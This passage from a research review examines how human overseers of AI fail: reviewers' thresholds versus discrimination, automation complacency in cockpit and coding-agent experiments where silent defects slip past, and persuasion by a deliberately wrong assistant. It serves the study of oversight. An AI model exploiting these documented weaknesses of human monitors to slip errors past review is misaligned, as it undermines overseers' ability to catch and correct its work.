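Both games assume that a check gives the right answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, covers checks that can be wrong. It measures how well a reviewer tells good outputs from bad ones (sensitivity) separately from the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an output (the criterion). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Distrust can lower a reviewer's threshold without changing their sensitivity.

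If 20 of 1,000 outputs (2%) are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 30% of good outputs will catch 16 errors and reject 294 good outputs, or about 18 needless rejections for each error caught. If the system improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, the same reviewer will make about 375 needless rejections for each error caught, because there are far fewer errors to catch.

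A reviewer who also catches 80% of errors but rejects only 5% of good outputs makes about 3 needless rejections for each error caught at the 2% rate, and about 62 at the 0.1% rate. This reviewer is better than the other one at telling good outputs from bad, which is not simply a matter of being more trusting.

The theory's standard assumption is that the apparent evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for good outputs and one for wrong ones. Under that assumption, we can calculate what would happen if the less discriminating reviewer just became more or less suspicious.

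| Reviewer, at 2% wrong | Good outputs rejected, of 980 | Errors caught, of 20 | Needless rejections per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak discrimination, trusting | 49 | 8 | 6 |
| Weak discrimination, wary | 294 | 16 | 18 |
| Weak discrimination, very suspicious | 490 | 18 | 27 |
| Good discrimination | 49 | 16 | 3 |

Greater suspicion catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. Going from wary to very suspicious catches about two more errors but rejects 196 more good outputs, or roughly 86 for each extra error. The extra suspicion is worth it if a missed error is 200 times as bad as a needless rejection, as it might be in a hospital pharmacy, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

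The best threshold therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common errors are. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that someone working with an automated alarm should have two thresholds, and need less evidence to act when the alarm has gone off than when it hasn't. A single general level of distrust doesn't allow for this difference.

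*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that measuring how accurate people are, or how often they agree with an AI system, doesn't show whether the system's design has moved their threshold. Two reviewers with the same accuracy may be making opposite mistakes, one accepting too many wrong outputs and the other rejecting too many correct ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers can become more suspicious without getting better at telling good work from bad. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The reviewers could always see the evidence exposing each error, and they caught nearly all the errors with or without the account. But when the evidence didn't identify the restaurant it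 described, adding a detailed account increased the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected from 39% to 60%, while their ability to tell good recommendations from flawed ones hardly changed.

The researchers calculate that when half the work is flawed, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. At the same rates, if only 2% of the work is flawed, a missed error must do more than 700 times as much harm. The effect varied widely among the five models, two of which barely changed. There were no human reviewers, so the experiment shows that the two quantities can diverge but gives little evidence of how often they do in people. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two thirds, and is far easier than asking anyone to be more trusting.

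*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets of human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI disagreed and was wrong.

People kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right. They mostly kept their own answer either way, so the 80% is weak evidence of healthy scepticism. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements and people ended up right in about 52%, so they would have done better by always following the AI. In the model that Berger and colleagues fitted to the data, this result comes from a limited ability to tell good advice from bad, combined with a general reluctance to take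 advice. Under the same model, reluctance is the better policy where people are more accurate than the AI.

### When checkers make mistakes

The two kinds of model can be combined by letting the checkers in *Trust or Check?* misjudge a developer and leave for good the first time they reject its product. With perfect checks, 11% of users had to be checkers for a developer to do better by acting safely. If checkers catch unsafe conduct 80% of the time and wrongly reject safe conduct 5% of the time, the figure rises to 15%. If they wrongly reject safe conduct 30% of the time, it rises to 56%, because a safe developer then keeps a checker for only about three rounds in ten.

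If checkers can't tell safe developers from unsafe ones at all, they abandon both at the same rate. Unsafe development is then more profitable however many people check, because it saves 0.5 and risks a fine of 0.1. Developers lose money when checkers abandon them, but they have no incentive to be safe.

Silent failures weaken the argument even more. If a check exposes unsafe conduct only 2% of the time, an unsafe developer earns 3.57 a round even when every user checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. The worry is not only theoretical, because experiments show that people miss the failures of usually reliable systems.

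False alarms are also an argument for checking less. In the repeated games that Perret and colleagues study, players sometimes defect by accident. Two players who always check and answer every defection with their own stop cooperating after the first accident, while a player who checks only occasionally may miss it and keep cooperating. Overlooking a mistake is sensible if it was a one-off, but if it was the first sign of a hidden fault, checking less lets the fault continue.

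Developers in *Trust or Check?* also never change their conduct partway through, but Perret and colleagues include a player who cooperates until the other side trusts them and then starts cheating. Against someone who checks only a quarter of the time after three good rounds, such a player would cheat in about three and a half of the remaining seven rounds on average, compared with one round against a constant checker. An AI company that tested its early releases carefully and then skimped on testing later updates would exploit trust in much the same way.

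Another simplification may understate the effect of distrust. Users in the game learn only from their own checks, so one person's discovery doesn't warn anyone else. If checkers published their findings or told journalists, a developer could lose blind adopters too, and fewer checkers would be needed.

Apart from the ability to recognise unsafe conduct, the game's most important assumption is that users can leave. A user who checks on a developer can influence it only by no longer using its product. An employee whose firm has bought the software can't do that, and neither can a benefits claimant whose case it decides. If nobody can leave, unsafe development earns 3.9 a round and safe development earns 3.5, however much unsafe conduct people notice, unless their complaints get the fine raised above 0.5.

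## Experiments on how people miss the errors of reliable systems

People who supervise real machines often miss errors when they check, or stop checking, whereas the game-theoretic models assume that a user who checks a developer always finds out whether its system is safe. Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, first with simulated cockpits and recently with AI agents that write software. Some of their experiments also test whether distrust makes people better at catching errors.

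### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Automation complacency occurs when people monitor a system less because it has usually been right, and so miss its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) were the first to measure its effect on performance. Their volunteers, who weren't pilots, steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to spot and correct any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between higher and lower for others.

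Volunteers whose system kept changing in reliability caught about four-fifths of the faults it missed, while those whose system's reliability stayed constant caught only about a third. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People seem to decide quickly how closely a machine needs watching, and seem to have no reason to change their minds when it always behaves the same way.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested volunteers whose only job was to watch the engine. These volunteers detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So the faults were easy enough to see, and the volunteers who missed them had their attention on other tasks. This matters for anyone who plans to use people as a safeguard, because few employers will pay someone only to watch a system that is nearly always right.

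Automation in real use is usually far more reliable than the automation in early experiments. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability, again with people who flew by hand while they monitored displays. The more reliable the system, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. They also monitored it less well as they gained experience with it, and did worst when the displays took more mental effort to follow.

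A missed fault doesn't prove that someone was careless. If a gauge goes wrong once a month, glancing at it every few minutes may be sensible, but a person who does so will probably miss a fault that lasts ten seconds. So some later researchers recorded what people looked at as well as what they missed.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

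Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a much-cited experiment in 1999 on how people respond when an automated aid makes mistakes. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

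Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six makes it 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the instruments in front of them contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

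These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they put the figure at about 81%. They relied on it too much even though, by Lee and See's standard, they trusted it too little. A survey of their trust would have recorded healthy scepticism, although they missed two in five of the events the aid didn't announce.

*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) presented the result as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84, because the aid's correct prompts prevented more errors than its failures caused.

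Complacency can outweigh the benefit of a better system, depending on how much the system improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so four get through. If an upgrade halves the number of wrong outputs to ten, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30% of them, seven get through, which is worse than before. If the upgrade had instead cut the wrong outputs to one in 1,000, only one error would get through even if the reviewer stopped checking. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when a system improves enough that reviewers relax but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

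### Warnings, colleagues and expertise

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Half of these one- and two-person crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. In training, some crews learned that they could check the instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group had a lesson on automation bias that explained both kinds of error and how to avoid them.

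None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors. Crews who had it made 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 for crews who had the ordinary training. Crews ordered to verify made 3.31, which wasn't reliably better than the ordinary training. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a partner made a difference.

The lesson resembles what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require, which is that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Judging by Skitka's results, this awareness may help people resist a wrong instruction but do little to help them notice a problem when the aid gives no instruction. A wrong instruction gives people something to compare with the gauges, but without an instruction they have to decide for themselves when to look.

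The failure of two-person crews is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix oversight by adding staff, but it doesn't settle whether the Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match is useful. Skitka's co-pilots didn't have to confirm anything separately, and they had 75 multiplication problems to work through while they helped to monitor.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the existing research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also wrote that automation bias affects experts and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The evidence supports this last claim if they meant that no training removes the bias entirely, but not if they meant that training is useless, since training reduced commission errors in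 Skitka's work.

Pilots are a good test of whether expertise protects people from a system's errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. An aid improved their decisions when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

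Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when decision-support software gave them wrong suggestions. Less experienced radiologists in the study were more likely to follow those suggestions.

### Whether less trusting people catch more failures

If distrust is a safeguard, people who trust a system less should catch more of its failures. Some evidence suggests they do. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) found that operators who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored it worse overall. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a study of 40 undergraduates in which those who scored high on "complacency potential", a general readiness to rely on machines, also monitored worse.

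But the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite used a similar questionnaire and found the opposite. Studies this small can easily disagree by chance, so a questionnaire about general attitudes to automation is a poor way to predict who will catch an error.

Opinions of the particular machine may predict a little more. Among 39 of Skitka's aided students, those who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors. (One sentence in Skitka's report reverses this relationship, but the figures are clear.) The correlation was −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors, so the students' estimates account for about 12% and 19% of the variance in those errors, respectively.

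A stronger predictor was the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. People can believe this and still have a low opinion of the aid, just as a manager can think poorly of an assistant and still leave a task to them.

None of these correlations shows that suspicion caused anyone to do better. Skitka's students estimated the aid's mistakes after the session, and a student who had caught some would report more of them. In Bailey's experiments, reliability varied between groups, and a more reliable system can both raise trust and give people less practice at spotting failures.

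A better test is to make some people more suspicious and then count what they miss. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) did something close to this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They tested 24 engineering students but had to discard one student's results. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the cause, and the students could look up the underlying readings themselves.

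The researchers warned every student that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. Half the students also saw it fail during training, when it failed to announce two of ten faults and the researchers told them about both misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid announced the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. With about ten students in each group, the difference is roughly six people, but it is too large to attribute to chance. The students who had seen failures also looked up more readings while the aid reported no faults, about 19 a minute versus 14.

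Three faults later, the aid again failed to report a fault, and nearly equal shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). Experiencing one real failure had apparently made the warned students better at catching faults the aid missed, which the warning alone had not done.

At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, whether or not they had seen the aid fail in training. Those who had seen it fail had learned to doubt its silence but not its diagnoses. According to Bahner and colleagues, students in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

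That is partly good, because calibrated trust should depend on the particular function. But it also means that experience with one kind of error may not prepare people for other kinds. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing references may check every reference from then on without checking its arithmetic.

Students who rejected the false diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who accepted it had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who make this kind of error may see the contradiction and decide to believe the machine, or may look at a reading without taking it in.

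### Silent defects from a coding agent

All these experiments used alarms and gauges, so participants could find the right answer by looking at the screen. The errors of an AI agent that writes software are harder to catch, because the work can look finished despite them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how programmers handle such errors.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they stopped examining an AI's work once it had proved reliable, and some didn't notice they had stopped until something went visibly wrong. One started paying attention again after seeing a citation to an article that didn't exist.

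The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote the program. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it contained a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions said plainly that passing didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

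In one task, the program had to total a gym member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants readily dealt with visible failures, since they couldn't hand in code that failed the check. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). (One participant didn't attempt their last silent-defect task.) For 34 of the 43 silent defects left in the finished work, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking them how sure they were would have done little to help find the bad code.

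Participants did two rounds of three tasks. Before the second round, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in round one and 18 of 35 in round two. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the recordings to see how far each person got.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant | Round one (of 36) | Round two (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| did some checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
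| checked something specific to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something in both rounds, so the low score in round one wasn't due to people accepting the code without checking it. Many of the checks couldn't have found the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its own code was right. In five cases over the two rounds, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, much like Bahner's students who looked up the right readings and still believed the aid.

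The improvement in round two is the best sign in the study that suspicion helps. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. But participants also had more practice by then, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't measure trust in AI. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed between rounds, falling from 4.17 to 4.09, even though people did better.

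Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the errors in it, perhaps because people can't learn from silent defects they never notice.

Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 where they missed it. Part of that gap must be the time it took to repair the code. But they also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they found the defect (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. The researchers learned nothing useful from participants' heart rates and very little from their eye movements.

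The difficulty of finding the defect mattered more than any of these factors. Participants caught 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a timetabling task, where the code merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends as much on the six defects the researchers chose as on the programmers, and is not a general rate.

### How long suspicion lasts

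Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects before they met a visible failure in that round and 40% afterwards, although the researchers had expected a visible failure to put people on their guard. But the timing made a difference. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

A single success may therefore be enough to undo the effect of a failure, but the evidence is limited. The 11 tasks came from six people. If those six had caught one more defect, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance would be about one in seven by a standard test on the tasks, which is too high to rule chance out. The paper's figures also differ by one, since 40% of 35 tasks is 14 but the two groups add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

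The coding experiment's result is also hard to reconcile with Bahner's experiment, where students who had seen the aid fail in training were still alert after it had correctly announced nine faults in a row. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that a failure affects people more strongly than a run of good performance does. The kind of failure may explain the difference. Bahner's students had seen the aid fall silent and then had to notice when it did so again, so they knew what to look for. In the coding experiment, people who saw a failed check with an explanatory comment learned nothing from it about how to find an error that passes the check.

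People in ordinary work rarely get the feedback that these participants got. Bahner's students learned of every fault they had missed, and the programmers saw their results halfway through. A programmer who ships a silent defect may not hear about it for months, and until then the agent appears to have succeeded again. Each undetected error therefore weakens suspicion as much as a correct answer would. Even programmers who stay suspicious need the skill to think of a test that would expose the defect and the time to run it.

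## Experiments on rejecting good advice and on improving judgement

A programmer who suspects everything a coding agent writes will reject some correct code. Rewriting it wastes time, and nobody notices the mistake because nothing breaks. Psychologists have studied this error by giving people good advice from a machine and seeing whether they take it. Other experiments test ways of teaching people to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, but several of those methods only make people more doubtful of both.

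### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the best-known explanation of why people reject good advice from machines. It reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people used real business students' application data to forecast how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of air passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants saw how the model had done on 10 or 15 practice cases, and then everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus.

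People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it beat the human forecasters in every study. Human forecasts about business students had 15–29% more error than the model's, and human forecasts about air passengers had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Among participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even those who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

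Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in human forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be chance. Dietvorst and colleagues later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

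Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. All participants received identical advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could revise the guess after seeing the advice. They moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's and 30% of the way towards advice labelled as human. Participants also relied more on advice labelled as an algorithm's when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected participants to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

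These findings are compatible, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results also preferred it or had no preference. The alternative mattered too. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's confidence in their own judgement.

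Even people who appreciated algorithms relied on them too little. When the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses, participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who had received the same algorithmic advice. However, the experiment asked only three forecasting questions.

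### Reactions to current AI

Aversion to AI seems to have faded. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourably to AI, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

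Whether people have to act on the advice also matters. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who evaluated answers to economic questions showed no bias against algorithms. A review that the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* likewise found that people had no preference when they only judged advice, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

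Seeing a chatbot make an error doesn't lower everyone's trust in it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) hadn't changed their trust. Another 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some of those who lost a lot of trust had apparently never heard of hallucinations until they saw an example in the survey.

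*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did rather than what they reported. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued with both groups against a correct answer that the students had been about 95% sure of beforehand.

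Among students who were told the right answer after each discussion, the assistant that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the assistant that had always been wrong talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% for the first assistant and 48% for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. These students had not learned that the second assistant was unreliable, because nobody had told them that its four previous answers were wrong.

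The 67% also shows a drawback of well-founded trust. Feedback taught students that the assistant was reliable, which made them more likely to believe it the one time it was wrong.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. When the AI had been right every time, it persuaded 90% of people on the last question, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A mixed record reduced the AI's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', much as in Dietvorst's studies. But the AI that had been wrong half the time was about as persuasive as a person with a perfect record. The researchers didn't tell participants what they were talking to, but 94% of those with an AI adviser guessed correctly.

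### False alarms and general scepticism

A 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton supports Parasuraman and Riley's point that operators learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter of alarms are real, someone who responds to a quarter of them without being able to tell which will miss, on average, three-quarters of the real emergencies.

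Many chatbots display a permanent notice that the system can make mistakes. If 2% of answers are wrong, the notice is a false alarm for the other 98%, and it doesn't show users which answers to check.

Research on misinformation has found a similar problem with teaching people to be sceptical. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

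Lessons that lower belief in true claims may still be useful, because they may lower belief in false claims further. Guess and colleagues found this in 2020 with a set of media literacy tips, which widened the gap between Americans' ratings of mainstream and false news by about a quarter. The better measure is therefore the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones.

Suppose a lesson lowers belief in false stories from 40% to 30% and belief in true stories from 70% to 60%. The gap is still 30 points, so the lesson has only raised people's threshold for believing a story, though an evaluator who counted only false beliefs would call it a success. If 95 of every 100 stories people see are true, the lesson makes them disbelieve 19 more true stories for each additional false story they reject.

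The same measure works for AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If they had overridden it at random, three-quarters of the overrides would have rejected correct advice, so they were only a little better than chance at spotting wrong advice. They were right in 62–67% of cases, depending on what the system showed them, and would have done better by always following it.

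The table compares this result with others. The gap is the share of correct advice people took minus the share of wrong advice they took.

| Experiment | Took correct advice | Took wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues: AI disagreed with the person | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Mishra and colleagues: AI's verdict alone | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Mishra and colleagues: verdict, breakdown and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |
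| Jones and colleagues: GPT-4.5, questions people were least sure of | 76% | 82% | −6 |
| Jones and colleagues: GPT-5, questions people were very sure of | 78% | 63% | 15 |
| Jones and colleagues: human adviser, questions people were very sure of | 65% | 33% | 32 |

The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and both the −6 and the difference between the gaps for GPT-5 and the human advisers could be due to chance. But the rate at which people took correct advice from AI ranged from 34% to 78%, while the gap never exceeded 15 points, so how readily people take advice is a poor guide to how well they tell good advice from bad.

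### Warnings, lessons and labels

A general warning is the easiest remedy, but if it has any effect, it mostly changes how readily people reject an output. *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2025) describes experiments in which people sorted images, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. The advice was right 90% of the time at first, gradually fell to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Half the participants were told to be sceptical and check the advice for themselves. They did no better than those who were told to use it.

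Participants' own suspicion came late and lasted too long. Their reported trust hadn't meaningfully changed when the advice's accuracy had dropped to 75%. Trust had fallen by the end of the period of unreliable advice and hadn't fully recovered after the advice became reliable again.

The instructions in Jones and colleagues' first two experiments also warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. When students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 89% of them on a question they had been unsure about. Every student got the warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little, but it was clearly not enough.

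Teaching people about AI is a more ambitious remedy, and governments often expect it to raise trust. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Tully, Longoni and Appel, is the best evidence against that expectation. They analysed data from many countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require a human mind. Their greater willingness to use it wasn't due to a higher opinion of its abilities or ethics.

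This is mainly a correlation, so it doesn't prove that taking a course on AI makes people less keen on it. But if understanding AI removes the awe, AI literacy lessons may lower adoption even when they succeed. Lower adoption wouldn't prove that the lessons worked, because people who no longer find AI magical may also give up uses that work well. A fair test would measure whether the lessons widened the gap between how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

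A label disclosing AI use also moves the threshold, because it appears on both good and bad work. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. The penalty was smaller among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI for the work is not quite legitimate.

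They also found that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure, people lose less trust on average by concealing their use whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in two. AI-written text is hard to identify with certainty, so for many people the chance is probably lower than that. General distrust of AI can therefore lead people to hide their use of it, and readers then lose a reason to check the work. A disclosure rule helps only if someone can enforce it.

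### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Designers often hope that explanations will help people catch more of an AI system's errors. Mishra and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation for an AI's verdict on a car's price. One showed the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications, and the other was a written explanation. Participants saw the verdict alone, with one of the explanations, or with both.

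With both additions, people's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. As the table shows, it rose because they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They caught 35.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% among people who saw only the verdict. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the additions would have made people less accurate, assuming the same rates of following and overriding.

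Agreement between the two assessments was especially misleading. The researchers had arranged the cases so that the AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. Yet when people could see the agreement, they caught only 25% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% when it was hidden. Seeing a disagreement made no difference. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

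An argument can help people who know enough to test it. Jones and colleagues gave some students a one-line hint from the AI instead of a discussion. On questions where students felt confident, in the early rounds without feedback, discussions persuaded them 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded them 25% and 32% of the time. The hints made students hard to persuade of anything, while the discussions seem to have shown some of them that the AI was wrong. On the questions students were least sure of, the AI persuaded them of false answers as often as true ones. The comparison is weakened because each assistant in the early rounds either always told the truth or never did.

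Stated uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones because, unlike a standing notice, it can vary from one answer to the next. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people answering medical questions. When the system introduced answers with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately overall, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. A less personal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

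The method depends on the system being less certain when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the system expresses doubt about 12 of the wrong answers and 98 of the correct ones. A user who checks those 110 answers can find 12 errors, whereas checking 110 at random would find about two. If the system is just as likely to doubt correct answers as wrong ones, checking the answers it doubts will find no more errors, on average, than checking the same number at random.

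### Deciding first, second opinions and feedback

Another approach makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation at once.

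People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save. If a decision takes four minutes alone and one minute with the AI, deciding alone and then reading the suggestion takes about five.

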